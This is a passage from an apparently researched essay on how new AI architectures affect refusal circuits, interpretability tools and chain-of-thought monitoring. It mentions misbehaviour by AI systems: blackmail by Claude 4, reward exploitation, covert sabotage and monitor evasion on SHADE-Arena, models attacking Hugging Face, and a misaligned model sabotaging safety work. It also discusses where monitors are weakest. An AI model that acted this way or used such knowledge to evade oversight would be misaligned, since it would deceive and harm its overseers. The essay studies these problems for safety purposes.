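The base models already separated harmful from harmless requests, most clearly in early attention layers, and post-training did not systematically improve this separation. But after post-training, harm-selective writing by the feed-forward blocks increased in all 18 pairs. It also moved towards the end of the network, with the last quarter of the layers contributing a median of 64% of the positive writing, up from 23%. Codestral-Mamba could recognise harm but rarely refused, which is consistent with a model that has the early separation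 but lacks the later harm-selective writing.

The training method matters too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters) in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on replies. The second added a chain of reasoning before each safety decision. The third, ORPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, much like DPO but without a reference model. Averaging their results over the three models gives the following rates.

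| Training | Harmful requests that succeed (WildJailbreak) | Harmful requests that succeed (StrongREJECT) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base model)** | 55.3% | 57.0% | 7.9% |
| **Fine-tuning on replies** | 42.4% | 24.2% | 52.7% |
| **Fine-tuning with reasoning** | 40.2% | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| **ORPO** | 14.7% | 1.7% | 32.7% |

Of the three methods, ORPO gave the strongest protection, and fine-tuning with reasoning had the fewest false refusals. Some of ORPO's extra caution may come from its different prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other methods used 20,000 prompts, four fifths of them harmless.

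Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the direction from fine-tuning with reasoning differed most from the others. In Llama, the components that most affected refusal also changed with the method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which suppressed refusal. After fine-tuning with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several such blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect under every method.

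These differences affect steering. In Gemma fine-tuned with reasoning, pushing towards refusal cut successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points when applied in the layers where the refusal direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points in the layers with the largest causal effect. Steering left Gemma's general knowledge intact, but in Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, steering at a strength of 10 cut accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5% to zero. The steering procedure can therefore be reused after a change of post-training, but someone has to choose the layers and strength again, and may find that no setting is both effective and harmless.

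None of the three methods involves reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues left it out because a model that generates its own training data would not learn from the same examples as the others. Their results make it likely that reinforcement learning also reshapes refusal circuits, but don't show how.

### Do models think before they refuse?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and found little sign that they use the reasoning they write before answering to weigh difficult requests. A linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The token alone was a much weaker predictor, so the activation contained information about the eventual refusal beyond which token it was.

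An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is idle, since some requests are easy and anyone could guess the outcome. Ri and colleagues therefore cut reasoning traces short and generated eight answers from each fragment. If q is the share of refusals among them, they measured the remaining uncertainty as

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. A refusal rate of 95% gives 0.19. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model.

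Turning reasoning on also did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The majority outcome stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where it changed, three of the models became more compliant with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious with both. Sentences in the traces often leaned towards refusal and then back, which looked like deliberation, but about 74% of these reversals came when at least 95% of the possible answers already agreed.

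Weng and colleagues found that, in six Qwen reasoning models, refusal writing stayed weak throughout the reasoning, then jumped just before the first word of the answer. This is compatible with the claim that the outcome is settled at the start, because a probe can predict a refusal from information about the request that the model will use later, before any layer has raised the score of a refusal word. In both studies, the relevant signal was strong at the start of the reasoning, weaker in the middle and strong again at the end. A monitor that samples activations only in the middle of a long trace would therefore be sampling where the signal is weakest.

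Written reasoning may thus be a poor record of why a model refused a request, even if it is useful on long calculations. It also seems to matter whether reasons appear during training or when the model is used. Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off in the datasets that taught Claude to explain its choices, so their improvement came from what the model had learned, not from additional reasoning before it answered. Ri and colleagues report that existing defences meant to encourage deliberation mostly made models refuse more, including when the request was harmless.

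### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Some agents trained by reinforcement learning produce no text to inspect. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC on the game without giving it a simulator or a search procedure. But it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it had learned to plan.

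The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, each of which keeps a separate memory vector for every square of the board. It runs these layers three times before every move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for the plan. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. To label the data, the researchers only had to let the agent finish the level and record what it did.

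A square's memory has 32 entries in each layer, so a probe with five possible answers needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights. That is too few to solve the puzzle, so the plan has to be in the memory already. The probes did much better on the memory than on the picture of the board, and the plans they decoded improved as the network got more time to compute. During training, these plans appeared at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

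Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on the plan. They built levels with a short route and a longer one and edited the agent's memory by adding the probes' weight vectors to it. They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route and the vector for the direction they wanted on squares along the longer one. The agent then often took the longer route, which it would normally avoid. Researchers use the same steering procedure on language models, although this agent has never processed text.

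Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using their own DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. They could predict its future actions with linear probes and change those actions by editing its memory. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles on difficult levels, which gave it more time to compute before committing itself, though it might have looked like confusion to someone who saw only the moves.

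In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the algorithm from the weights. Some entries in each square's memory represent pushing a box from that square in a given direction. The network extends chains of these planned pushes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a chain runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it.

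This is a more complete account of planning than anyone has for a large language model, but planning is unusually easy to study in Sokoban. The network's memory is laid out like the board, so researchers know where to look, and a plan is just a list of moves. The two groups also studied the same type of network and had an author in common, so their results are not fully independent.

### Chess concepts with and without names

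AlphaZero is larger, and its game, chess, leaves more room for ideas that are hard to put into words. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed its network for concepts people already use, such as material, mobility and king safety. They took many of the labels from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They repeated the test for each layer and at many points in training to map where and when each concept became readable.

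Many of the concepts were linearly readable, although AlphaZero had learned only from its own games. So a network can arrive at human concepts without human data, at least in a game whose rules make those concepts useful. But the study did not test whether editing the concepts changed the moves, so it is unclear whether the network relies on them.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) provide that kind of causal evidence for a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token. They replaced the activations on single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. In some positions, the squares where this most affected Leela's output included the destination of a later move in its predicted line of play. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with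 92% accuracy in positions where Leela's predictions gave a single best line.

Probing for known concepts can't find unknown ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players might not have. They compared the activations along a strong line of play with those along a weaker alternative, and looked for a direction with few nonzero entries on which the stronger line always scored higher. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the direction only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded directions that human games already captured well.

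Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of those positions, and tried new positions. All four improved. The study had few players and no comparison group, so part of the gain may come from practice, but it is some evidence that people can learn an idea from a network before they have a word for it.

### What is lost without language?

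The most obvious loss for a safety team is written reasoning, because a monitor of a Sokoban or chess agent has only the agent's actions and activations. Researchers have decoded plans from DRC's activations, so activations can partly replace written reasoning, but building the probe requires labelled examples. In Sokoban, the labels come from playing a level to the end. Getting labels this way from an agent that controls real equipment would mean waiting to see what it does, which the monitor may be meant to avoid.

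Lenses also lose their vocabulary when a network doesn't output words. A version of the Jacobian lens for AlphaZero could rank moves, since the network outputs moves, and this might reveal a move it is considering. But it could not return words such as "fake" or "panic", which made the lens useful on Claude. Schut and colleagues got around the lack of names by teaching a concept through examples, but that required a strong student who already understood the game. It would be much harder to use this method to decide whether an unfamiliar concept in an autonomous agent is dangerous.

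Losing pretraining on human text is less visible but may matter more for alignment. Nearly everything that worked in *Teaching Claude Why* was text: advice, explanations, a constitution and stories. These methods assume a model that has already learned what honesty and blackmail are and can recognise a character who behaves well. An agent that starts from random parameters has no such character to strengthen. Its developers have to express everything they want through the reward, as Christiano and colleagues did with human comparisons of short clips, and where the reward leaves something out, the agent has no sensible behaviour to fall back on.

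Human text has drawbacks as well as benefits, since it includes stories about malicious AIs that may have encouraged Claude 4's blackmail. AlphaZero learned without human text, so it was never exposed to those stories, but it also learned nothing about what people might object to. This is harmless in a board game because the rules limit it to legal moves.

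## What would a paradigm shift cost safety research?

An agent that learned without human text would be an extreme case, but even a modest change of architecture creates work for safety researchers. They have to refit their tools, check that the refitted tools still measure the right thing, and discard whatever worked only on the old model. This takes money and labour, and in the meantime people may already be using a new model that nobody can inspect properly.

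### How long has adaptation taken?

Researchers have usually run their first tests on a new architecture within a few months, but tools for reading its new components have taken much longer. The table uses the date each model or paper first appeared.

| New architecture or tool | Adaptation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Mamba** (December 2023) | First tests of steering, lenses, probes and fact editing (April 2024) | 4 months |
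| **Mamba** | Steering through activation bottlenecks (February 2026) | 26 months |
| **Mamba** | Sparse autoencoder for recurrent state (May 2026) | 29 months |
| **Huginn** (February 2025) | Logit lens and coda lens (July 2025) | 5 months |
| **LLaDA** (February 2025) | Preference training in LLaDA 1.5 (May 2025) | 3 months |
| **LLaDA** | Refusal training for any order in A2D (September 2025) | 7 months |
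| **Jacobian lens** (July 2026) | Versions for looped models and Mamba (September 2026) | 2 months |

Most of the short lags were for methods that needed little change. Paulo and colleagues could apply steering and lenses to Mamba's residual stream with almost no modification. The recurrent state has no counterpart in a transformer, so Young had to design a new kind of feature for it. Sparse autoencoders for language models already existed when Mamba appeared, so the lack of the basic tool does not explain the 29-month lag.

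Some of that delay probably reflects a lack of interest rather than difficulty. In February 2026, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* still called the interpretability of state-space models "relatively underexplored". Yet *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) had already described their growing use in chat assistants and coding tools, and the lack of principled methods for understanding what they had learned.

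Adapting a technique to a new architecture can go quickly once someone takes it on. Wang and Reid adapted the Jacobian lens to both looped models and Mamba. If they started when the original study came out and had no other help, the two projects took at most about four person-months.

Developers can start even earlier, because they have the model first. Engels, McDougall and colleagues, a group that includes Google DeepMind researchers, posted *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* in June 2026, the same month Google released the model.

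A first test is far from a working safeguard. In the 2024 tests, steering had little effect on refusal in Mamba, and Bosco and Srinivasan's causal study of refusal in Falcon-Mamba did not appear until 2026. The table also omits failed adaptations that were never published, so typical lags are probably longer than those listed.

Even four months is long compared with the life of a leading model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has a different form of attention, four months after Kimi K3. A team that had just finished its checks on K3 would have had to start repeating some of them immediately.

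### Fitting is cheap, but checking is not

The computing time needed for refitting depends heavily on the tool. The next table converts published running times into GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). The Jacobian lens figures are ranges because Wang and Reid used between one and three B200 processors. The natural language autoencoder ran on older H100s, so the comparison is rough.

| Tool | Model | Approximate GPU-hours |
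|---|---|---|
| **Jacobian lens, four targets** | Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 3–8 |
| **Jacobian lens, two targets** | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 5–15 |
| **Natural language autoencoder, reinforcement learning stage** | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 576 |
| **Cross-layer transcoder** | A model with 9 billion parameters | Thousands |

A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, imitates a model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features, which researchers use to trace circuits. Barez and colleagues consider this approach intractable for the largest models. By contrast, a single B200 GPU could refit the Jacobian lenses for Qwen in less than a day.

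A new architecture can make this work easier or harder. A lens works across Huginn's repetitions, so covering all sixteen takes about as much work as covering one. Mixture-of-experts layers make the work harder. When a researcher replaces an activation in one such layer, later layers may send the token to different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the new route. Barez and colleagues point out that the number of possible routes also makes circuits harder to search for.

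Checking the results takes more judgement than fitting the tool. The software often raises no error when a measurement fails, as happened with the first lens on Ouro. In another example, Wang and Reid counted how many words from an 80-word list remained readable in Mamba's recurrent state. For Mamba-1, the count was 0.3 with lenses on only some layers and 7.5 with lenses on all 63 available layers. For Mamba-2, it rose from 3.1 with 23 layers to 6.7 with 63. In the partial results, newer versions of Mamba seemed to keep more words readable, but that trend disappeared once the coverage was equal.

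The result also depends on how the words are counted. On the looped models, Wang and Reid first counted words that ranked near the top of a lens reading and found 2.4 for Ouro and 1.8 for Huginn. They then counted words that helped to reconstruct the activation and found about twice as many, 4.9 and 3.6. The original study of Claude had found about 25. None of these numbers measures how much a model remembers, because each depends on what the lens can extract.

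Negative results are especially hard to interpret on an unfamiliar model. Wang and Reid showed Huginn passages of text and asked it to name the author, without asking about the language. The lens found the passage's language 100% of the time when the task made it relevant and 62% of the time when it didn't. But Huginn named the right author in none of eight trials. A researcher who scored only the answers might have concluded that the model hadn't identified the language, when in fact it was too weak to do the rest of the task.

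Interpretability results can fail to replicate even on an ordinary transformer. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the lens's results on a small transformer from 2019. Such a failure could come from the model, the code or the method, and finding out which can easily take longer than fitting the lens.

Barez and colleagues note that interpretability still has no widely accepted standards for evaluation, so everyone who adapts a tool has to show anew that it works. One of their suggestions could reduce this work. Researchers could build a set of artificial tasks with known internal mechanisms, train each new architecture on them, and check whether the tool finds those mechanisms. The same tasks could be reused for later models, though success on a small task wouldn't guarantee success on a large language model.

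### What would researchers throw away?

Probes and steering vectors would be the smallest loss. Each is a list of numbers that researchers can recompute by running the original labelled prompts through the new model. With few labelled examples, translating a probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba sometimes worked better than fitting a new one.

Trained sparse autoencoders take more work to replace, because someone also has to work out what each feature means. But catalogues of features are already short-lived. Only 316 of the 2,048 features in Young's main autoencoder were active on held-out text, and these fell into two broad groups, those that closely matched individual writes to the state and those that didn't. When Young retrained the autoencoder, the two groups stayed similar in size, but almost none of the individual features came back. A change of architecture would therefore destroy a catalogue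 that might not have survived retraining the autoencoder on the same model. The finding that there are two groups is more likely to last.

Safety arguments that rely on written reasoning are a more serious loss. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety case in which the developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then shows that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that depends on written reasoning.

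Adding layers threatens the first part. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. If that held over a larger range, doubling the layers would let the model do tasks about six times as long. Suppose a developer considers a model safe because it can do only five-minute tasks without written reasoning, and would consider it dangerous if it could do 20-minute tasks. Doubling the layers would raise the limit to about 31 minutes, so the developer's safety argument would fail.

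The estimate is uncertain, as the post acknowledges, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. The post also cites a rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. A safety case based on that ability would last longer than one based on general problem-solving. With either measure, the developer could keep the argument's structure and the test questions but would have to collect new evidence. If the new model did nearly all its reasoning in activations, the first part would probably be false and the second would apply to very little.

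### Architectures that outsiders can't see

All of this assumes that researchers know what the new architecture is, but outsiders usually don't for the strongest closed models. The public first heard about GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Raschka, who catalogues language model designs, thought the journalist might have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model uses three to four loops, based on a single public statement about its depth.

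Outsiders who don't know a model's design also can't determine why it has become harder to monitor. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says architectural changes were not the reason in Astra's case. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes the public evidence as consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. An experiment that varied only the depth could help decide between these two accounts, but only OpenAI could run it on Astra.

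Outsiders can study small open models instead. The largest open looped model that the post on Astra mentions is Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses about 2 billion of them for each token and runs its loop twice. Conclusions drawn from small models would have to hold for a much larger closed model despite differences in size, training data and perhaps design. That is hard to expect, since Young's method did no better than chance when transferred between two open models from the same family.

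A developer could disclose the most relevant property without revealing the whole design. Redwood Research proposes reporting opaque serial depth, the longest chain of basic operations through which information can pass without becoming text. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

depth = layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(context length) + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the same layers four times raises it to 20,640. Redwood Research found no open model with ordinary written reasoning above 17,000, so four loops would be enough to push this otherwise unremarkable model past all of them.

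The measure also shows differences that a layer count would miss. Kimi K3's recurrent layers give it considerably more depth per layer than most open transformers, which Redwood Research finds somewhat concerning. But its theoretical depth may overstate how much reasoning it can do, because a long series of simple operations doesn't necessarily produce a long series of reasoning steps.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish independently verified depths for their most capable models, including internal prototypes. The verifier could interview employees without needing to see the architecture, and employees would have a confidential way to report false claims. Outsiders could use the published depths to judge how worried to be, but to test a probe or lens on the model, they would need access to its activations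 or a developer willing to run the tests for them.

### Does interpretability need structure to stay fixed?

A pessimistic view is that these losses reveal a basic weakness in interpretability. Its methods rest on the assumptions that models will keep much the same structure as they become more capable, and that knowing this structure lets researchers predict whether a model is safe. A detailed map of a transformer's attention heads might be useless for understanding a successor that does the same job in another way.

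New architectures are only one way the structure could change. A company can put an unchanged model inside an agent that keeps notes and calls other programs. If the agent stores its plan in a file, a probe for plans in the model's activations may not detect it. AI systems might also design new architectures without regard for whether people can understand them, or modify themselves while in use.

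The best reply is that structure doesn't have to stay fixed forever. It has to stay fixed long enough for researchers to adapt their tools and then use them. A simple ratio captures this:

share of time without tested tools = adaptation time / time between changes

If a major change comes once a year and adaptation takes four months, developers lack tested tools for a third of the time. If adaptation takes 29 months, as it did for sparse autoencoders on Mamba's state, they never catch up. The pessimistic view therefore looks too strong for steering and probes in the residual stream, but much closer to the truth for detailed accounts of mechanisms.

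Moving a plan out of the network can make it easier to find if the agent's notes are ordinary text, because a monitor can read text more easily than activations. The danger is greater if the agent stores its memories as vectors, which is why Redwood Research's measure counts chains of such memories towards a model's depth.

Self-modification is a harder case, because an agent that changed its own structure every day would leave researchers no time to adapt their techniques. We can't infer what would happen then from the experiments on Mamba, looped models or text diffusion. A developer could forbid such changes or require new tests after each one.

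### What would carry over to a very different system?

The optimistic view is that much of safety research, of which interpretability is only a part, needs just a system that learns and acts. Evaluations, and the software that generates test cases and searches the results, can work with any system that takes the same inputs. Sparse decomposition might work on any network that uses only a little of what it has learned at a time. Researchers can also repeat an experiment even when its result doesn't carry over. For example, if training a language model to cheat on coding tasks makes it misbehave elsewhere, they can run the same test on its successor.

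A test may still run on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. A set of questions that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently. Even without a change of architecture, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that chat tests missed a model's misbehaviour on agentic tasks. A partial remedy is to train the new system to have a known flaw, then check whether the test detects it. This makes validation more work, and an artificial flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

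An indirect argument for optimism may matter more. Language models will probably help to design, test and monitor whatever replaces them. If they are honest and good at safety research, today's work on aligning them could benefit the next system even if none of its tools carry over. But a misaligned language model could sabotage the work or make a successor loyal to itself, and even a well-aligned one could speed up the arrival of a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

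Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a larger shift. In his view, the most dangerous future systems will learn in a more brain-like way, by building a model of the world from their own experience and acting on internal rewards. Language models get much of their humanlike behaviour from imitating people. Without that source, the designers of a brain-like system would have to work out which rewards lead to something like compassion or honesty. If he is right, methods that strengthen a well-behaved character learned from human text would not solve that problem.

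Some evidence suggests that a paradigm shift would not make every current technique obsolete. Researchers could read and change plans in a Sokoban agent that had never seen text, and RLHF began with agents trained from random parameters. Designers could also bring human concepts into a brain-like system by having a language model judge its behaviour and supply part of its reward, though agents are known to exploit learned rewards. The case for continuity is therefore stronger for inspecting a system than for shaping its motivations. If brain-like systems do replace language models, Byrnes seems right that today's methods for shaping a model's character would lose most of their basis.

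### Could AI agents redo the work?

The lags above might shrink if AI agents adapted the tools, since parts of the job suit them well. An agent can write the code that attaches a lens to a new layer, fit the lens and check that the derivatives aren't all zero. It can then repeat the experiments that people ran on the old model and compare the results.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are the best evidence so far that agents can do work like this. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each alignment failure they worked on came with a way to measure progress. Much of the work of adapting a tool has similar feedback, because the goal is to reproduce a known result.

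The difficulty comes when the new result differs from the old one, because someone has to decide whether the model is different or the measurement is wrong, and no benchmark contains the answer. Models have done badly on a related kind of judgement, choosing the better of two safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

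The test has only 92 pairs, so someone who guessed on all of them would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The scores therefore provide little evidence of good judgement in any of the models, and they don't prove that newer models are worse. Models might be better at checking a measurement than at choosing between proposals. Still, a developer who let agents adapt a tool would be wise to have people check the surprising results, which would limit how much time the agents saved.

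Faster adaptation reduces the share of time developers spend without tested tools only if adaptation speeds up more than architectural change does. Suppose a change comes every 12 months and adaptation takes four, leaving developers without tested tools for a third of the time. If agents make both four times as fast, a change comes every three months, adaptation takes one, and the share stays at a third. If human checking limits adaptation to twice its original speed, it takes two of every three months, and the share doubles to two thirds.

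### Should developers hold an architecture fixed?

If adaptation is slow and expensive, developers could avoid much of that work by keeping the current architecture. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that language models are a fortunate starting point because they learn to speak, and absorb human knowledge and values, long before they could take control from people. Developers can also talk to them during alignment and ask for their help. Replacing them would give up known advantages for a system whose properties nobody has tested.

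Most of those advantages come from training on human text, and none of them requires a transformer. A hybrid model such as Kimi K3 has them too. There is therefore a stronger case for preserving particular properties than for preserving every layer of the transformer. The main ones are pretraining on human language and the need to reason in writing on hard problems. Developers could then adopt a more efficient recurrent layer but limit how much a model can reason between written tokens.

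*When capabilities work is the safe bet* takes the argument further. If language models are unusually easy to align, it reasons, then helping them reach superhuman ability before any other kind of AI could reduce the overall risk. The calculation is

risk = P(language models first) × (their risk) + P(something else first) × (its risk)

Suppose language models have a 70% chance of reaching AGI first and carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, while the alternative carries a 60% risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32%. Reducing the risk from language models by a tenth, to 18%, lowers the total to 30.6%. Reducing the risk from the alternative, which is closer to what Byrnes works on, by a tenth, to 54%, lowers the total to 30.2%. Raising the chance that language models come first by a tenth, to 77%, lowers the total to 29.2%.

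These numbers are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work. If that raised the risk from language models from 20% to 24%, the total risk would be 32.3% and the benefit would be gone. Advances in language models can also help people build the alternative paradigm. The calculation is a better argument for studying more than one paradigm than for speeding up work on the current one.

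Holding even a few properties fixed costs developers money, and estimates of how much vary widely. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that refused to use them would then need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. But the post on Astra quotes a much smaller gain, with running a block twice worth about 1.38 times as many parameters. Kahn also mentions a second commercial motive for such designs, since competitors find it harder to copy a model whose reasoning they can't read.

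Developers may face less pressure to add many loops than to add a few. According to a research summary that Claude Fable wrote for the post, loop counts have fallen at larger scale, from an average of 32 in Huginn's training to two in Loopie. If a small number of loops is the most efficient choice at scale, developers would give up little by limiting depth. Nobody has published a direct test of this at the size of the leading models.

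Written reasoning has already helped investigators explain a real incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways they could work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer that gave up readable reasoning would use less computing power but might be unable to explain a future incident.

No company can keep models' reasoning readable across the whole industry on its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, pointed out that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for a common technical standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish standard evaluations of how readable their models' reasoning is, which would reveal a decline in readability but wouldn't prevent it. Redwood Research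 wants more disclosure, asking each company to publish how it will trade performance against monitorability and roughly how much of its research goes into architectures that could make monitoring harder.

A limit on depth has a practical advantage over a limit on monitorability, because a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it, when abandoning the design is much cheaper than after a large training run. But the limit would have to cover every setting in which the model could run well. Huginn's operators can choose the number of loops, and a company could release such a model with few loops and add more when a competitor caught up.

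Limiting depth may also achieve little unless the limit is very low. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, says this is the view of the circuit complexity experts he has asked, and he regards a limit in the hundreds as effectively no limit. Leading models may already be deep enough for that objection to apply, in which case keeping the current architecture would slow the loss of monitoring without making today's models safe.
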